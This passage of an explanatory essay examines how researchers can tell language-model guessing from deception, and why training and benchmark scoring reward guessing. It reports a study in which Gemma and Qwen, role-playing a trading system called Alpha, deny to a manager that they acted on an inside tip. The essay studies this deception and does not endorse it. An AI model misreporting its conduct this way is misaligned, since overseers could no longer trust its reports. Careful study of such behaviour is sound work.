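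Real guesses can be easy to spot by repeating the question. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave dates in July, June and January, but his birthday is in the autumn. OpenAI's summary of the same work, *Why language models hallucinate*, describes a popular chatbot that gave three different wrong titles for Kalai's dissertation.

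Neither test is foolproof. As the evidence on calibration showed, post-training can concentrate a model's probability on its best guess, so the model may repeat a guess as consistently as an error. An answer can also change with the context without the model lying. A model that tends to agree with users may say "Sydney" to someone who has just suggested it, whether or not anyone gains from the mistake. To identify a lie, a researcher has to show that the model favours the falsehood because it misleads.

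### Four mistaken inferences about deception

Shkolnikov defines deceit as an output that misrepresents information the system has, with the intent both to mislead someone and to achieve an objective. To show how easily researchers could misapply the label, Shkolnikov imagines a system that flips two coins. One determines whether it prints that it will trade on inside information, and the other whether it prints that it will tell the user. A quarter of the time, it prints that it will trade and not tell the user. This output looks like a plan to deceive, but the coins are independent and nothing in the system favours misleading anyone.

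Shkolnikov names four mistakes that researchers can make about real models, and tests each on Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B.

*Deferred commitment* is the mistake of taking a later report of a choice as evidence that the choice existed earlier. The secret-choice experiments showed why this fails, and the same caution applies to a model's explanations. The models gave reasons for an option even though the sampler had drawn it and the program had then added it to the conversation.

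*Selection misattribution* means assuming that a model favoured whatever the sampler picked. Shkolnikov showed Gemma and Qwen a log of twenty equipment events and asked yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether more than five entries recorded a warning. The sampler excluded very unlikely tokens, which left the false answer possible in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 for Qwen. In those cases, about one in five sampled answers was false, including some where the model favoured the true answer.

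If a model assigns the true answer a probability of 80%, false statements in 20% of runs at a temperature of 1 are not by themselves evidence of intent. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 would reduce the rate to about 6%, and greedy decoding would reduce it to zero, with no change to the network.

Checking only which answer ranks first can miss deception. Suppose a model gives the true answer a probability of 95% when lying brings no reward and 60% when lying brings a reward. The true answer ranks first both times, but the incentive has raised the rate of false statements from 5% to 40%. This increase is better evidence of deception than the ranking in either situation.

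*Utility misattribution* is the mistake of assuming that a model favours a falsehood because of what misleading someone would achieve. Here Shkolnikov does measure a change between situations. The models play Alpha, a trading system that trades on a secret tip about a merger. A manager then asks Alpha whether it had inside information. The probability of a denial was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen when the manager didn't already know about the tip.

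This is the best evidence in the study for something like deception, but it is shaky. The effect was 59 and 25 points with positively worded questions, but only 8 and 1 with negatively worded ones. The prompts in which the manager knew about the merger also repeated that Alpha had heard about it early, and this reminder alone could make a truthful answer more likely. A follow-up experiment on the wording was inconclusive.

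Giving Alpha the objective of maximising returns also made denials more common. But it did so even when a denial would forfeit the gains, by 3 points for Gemma and 4 for Qwen. A model that was pursuing profit should have become more truthful in that case. (Shkolnikov treats this comparison as exploratory, because the models often failed check questions about the payoffs.)

*Emergence misattribution* is the mistake of concluding that a model invented a deceptive strategy when the strategy may have come from the prompt or the training text. Telling Alpha to hide the source of the tip raised the probability of a denial by 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, compared with only giving it a motive to do so. This is unsurprising, since a direct instruction usually has more effect than a hint. It also doesn't show where the denials came from when there was no instruction.

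Where the strategy came from also matters less for judging a model's honesty than for judging its independence. A person who learned to lie from films is still lying. Shkolnikov's own definition of deceit allows the objective to come from outside the system, so a model could be deceitful without counting as an independent schemer.

### Harm without a prior choice

A user who acts on a false answer is no better off if the answer was drawn at random. Shkolnikov grants this and points out that even old poker programs harmed gamblers. Shanahan and colleagues likewise argue that a user whom a chatbot tricked into sending money would take little comfort in learning that the chatbot was only playing a role.

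Developers can't blame the draw either, because they control the whole distribution. They train the model, and they or their customers choose the temperature and the rule for excluding unlikely tokens. In the equipment-log test, that rule made a false answer impossible in 357 of 480 cases for Gemma. If a service answers a million questions with an 80% chance of being right on each, about 200,000 of its answers will be wrong. The developer can predict that number without knowing which answers will be wrong.

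The remedy still depends on the cause. A lower temperature or a majority vote over several runs prevents errors from unlucky sampling, but it doesn't fix a consistent error, which requires better training data or a search tool. A model that guesses needs to decline more often. If a model deceives, the developer has to find out what in its training or instructions encourages it to mislead people.

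### Belief without a stored choice

Lying ordinarily means saying something you believe to be false, so a model can lie only if it has something like beliefs. Philosophers disagree about whether a stable tendency to name Canberra as Australia's capital is enough to count as a belief, given that no particular answer exists until the model writes it.

Shanahan and colleagues view a chatbot as playing a character, and they attribute beliefs to the character, not to the model. Suppose developers finished training a model before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, and the model still names France as champions. On this view, it is playing a helpful, knowledgeable person from 2018, who would believe that. If it gives the same answer every time, that reflects a stable character rather than a belief held by the model. They wrote mainly about base models and acknowledge that the distinction between model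 and character may start to break down after post-training.

Herrmann and Levinstein reject one common argument for such scepticism, which is that a model can't really know anything because all it does is predict sequences. Shanahan made this argument in an earlier essay, and they say it confuses a system's goal with its method. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but we track the truth because doing so helped us reproduce. Predicting text could likewise lead a network to keep track of what is true.

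In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), they propose four criteria for calling something inside a network a belief:

- Accuracy: what researchers read from the network should mostly be true on topics where the model ought to know the answer.
- Coherence: a model that represents "Paris is in France" as true should represent "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a statement shouldn't matter.
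- Uniformity: the same way of reading the network should work for cities, numbers and other subjects.
- Use: the representation should influence what the model writes.

To test whether a model uses its internal representation of what is true, a researcher might ask it whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain, while altering its internal state so that it represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model then recommends the newspaper, it was using that representation.

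A network can meet each criterion to varying degrees, and current evidence is mixed. The early truth probes that failed on negated sentences are a problem for coherence, and the correctness probes that failed on new subjects are a problem for uniformity.

None of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria for belief requires a stored choice. The use criterion concerns the probabilities that the network produces before a word is sampled. A model could therefore believe that Canberra is Australia's capital without having chosen to write "Canberra", and sampling "Sydney" by chance wouldn't change that belief. But a model that reliably answers "Canberra" might have no representation that meets the criteria, in which case Herrmann and Levinstein wouldn't find it helpful to speak of belief. Their approach also makes lying testable in principle, because a lying network would represent a statement as false,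 use that representation, and write the statement anyway.

Keeling and Street are more cautious about degrees of confidence. They argue that researchers who attribute confidence to a model generally mean it literally, as a mental state that helps explain what the model does. They find it plausible that models have such states but consider the evidence inconclusive. A probe that predicts which statements are true might be detecting an attitude other than confidence that happens to correlate with truth.

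They also doubt the usual measurements of a model's confidence. Answer frequencies depend on the temperature and on which tokens the sampler excludes, neither of which is part of the model. Sampling at temperature 1 with no tokens excluded removes this distortion, but they see no established reason why the resulting frequencies should match the model's confidence. Token probabilities are also hard to interpret. If "Yes" has a probability of 70% and "probably" has 12%, there is no obvious way to combine them into one degree of belief.

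For base models, the theory of semantic calibration supplies part of the missing reason by explaining why answer frequencies should match accuracy, but it doesn't show that those frequencies reflect a mental state. So for Keeling and Street, a stable tendency to answer "Canberra" is compatible with confidence but doesn't establish it.

Their objection to stated percentages seems too strong, however. They argue that a percentage can't directly indicate a model's confidence because the model draws it at random. A percentage drawn at random can still be evidence of the model's confidence, just as a noisy thermometer's reading is evidence of the temperature, and repeated draws provide more evidence.

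### Why training and scoring reward guessing

Developers don't need to settle what belief is to reduce guessing. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, trace guesses to two stages of development. The first is training on text. They compare writing a true statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid, when half the examples are valid and half are random errors. Any base model can do the judging, by counting a statement as valid if its probability is above a cutoff. They prove that

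$$\text{error rate in writing} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{error rate in judging} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

where $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration. For birthdays that the training text never mentions, judging is no better than chance, so its error rate is about 1/2. Each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, which makes $|V|/|E|$ tiny. A well-calibrated base model will therefore get nearly all such birthdays wrong. They also show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

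A model could avoid all these errors by always writing "I don't know". But its probabilities would no longer match its training text, and $\delta$ would be large. The result therefore applies to base models and doesn't make false answers inevitable after post-training.

Kalai and colleagues blame the scoring of tests for language models' tendency to guess. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing can raise a score but never lower it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gives partial credit. A model that admits uncertainty will rank below an otherwise identical one that always guesses, so developers who compete on these tests have a reason to prefer the one that guesses. Their account of the incentives is plausible, but they don't test it by training models under different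 scoring rules.

### A penalty for wrong answers

Their remedy is to put a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, its expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} \;=\; \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The preprint prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6, so it should decline. At a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer costs 1 point, and the same model can expect to gain 0.2.

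The 2026 version for *Nature*, which Georgia Tech announced as *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations*, has an equivalent rule. Moon (2026) explains in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that under this rule, declining earns $t$ points, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. If $t$ is 0.75, a model that is 60% sure should still decline, because answering would earn only 0.6 points on average.

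Random sampling complicates the rule. Suppose a calibrated model assigns a probability of 80% to one answer and 20% to another, and the threshold is 75%. If it always writes the more probable answer, it can expect to gain 0.2 points. If it draws an answer at random according to these probabilities, it is right only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²) and can expect to lose 0.28 points. The model should therefore answer in the first case and decline in the second, even though it has the same information in both.

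### Whether models follow the rule

Moon reports that in the case study for *Nature*, four leading models declined questions more often as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four still scored worse than a model that declined every question.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found even less response. They varied the stated penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points. At 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. The models, which included Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, kept answering almost every question, even the expert-level ones in Humanity's Last Exam. Explicitly telling them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

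The researchers then made the decision for each model by applying the correct threshold to its stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of 10 or more, this raised the average score, scaled by the size of the penalty, from −0.52 to −0.17 for Gemini 3 Flash and from −0.54 to −0.09 for GPT-5 mini. These gains partly support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that models often know they may be wrong but fail to act on it. However, all ten models in their results still scored below zero after the correction, so declining every question would have been better. The models' stated confidence was far too poorly calibrated for good decisions, with calibration errors ranging from 0.47 to 0.85.

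A model's confidence does seem to influence whether it declines to answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested GPT-4o on 1,000 questions without stating a confidence threshold for answering. The model's confidence, measured from its token probabilities, was a far better predictor of which questions it would decline than the questions' difficulty. But a stated threshold may not replace the model's usual one. Moon cites a test by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o declined 47% of questions when the stated threshold was only 10%.

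Moon's own experiments show that models can become more willing to decline questions without following the confidence threshold they are given. The experiments tested 12 versions of four small open models, taken from different stages of post-training. At a threshold of 75%, the models declined 20% of questions on average. Adding one line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without the line, the higher threshold made them decline slightly less often. On 1% to 40% of questions, depending on the model, a model declined at one threshold but answered at a stricter one, which is inconsistent with any fixed level of confidence.

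Poor estimates by the models of their own accuracy can't fully explain this. Moon also told the models the probability that a candidate answer was right, and asked them whether to give it or decline. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.04.

A program outside the model can apply the threshold instead. Moon used P(True), the probability a model gives to its own answer being true, and adjusted it to match the model's accuracy on labelled questions. At a threshold of 50%, this method clearly beat the "I abstain" instruction. But when Moon adjusted P(True) on trivia questions and applied it to PopQA's questions about obscure subjects, the method scored worse at a threshold of 75% than declining every question.

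Training has had mixed results. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to follow thresholds of 50% and 90%, and it then answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. Training on four thresholds corrected this, and the model answered 64% at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. But what the models had learned was fragile. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt, the model trained on two thresholds went from answering 1% of questions at a threshold of 75% to answering over 90%. The same training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, which scored above zero at 75%, a threshold it hadn't trained on.

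According to Moon, other groups have had some success by training a separate model for each penalty. Some reinforcement learning has produced models that decline to answer anything. In the Beam report, however, reinforcement learning reduced confident errors without much loss of accuracy, which suggests that developers can teach a model to decline more sensibly even if it doesn't follow a stated threshold.

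Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories, since a good response may hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask a question. Penalties also do little to prevent confident errors. A model that wrongly names Sydney in 98% of runs, and is 98% sure of it, would follow the rule correctly by answering even at a threshold of 90%, and would lose nine points for the error.
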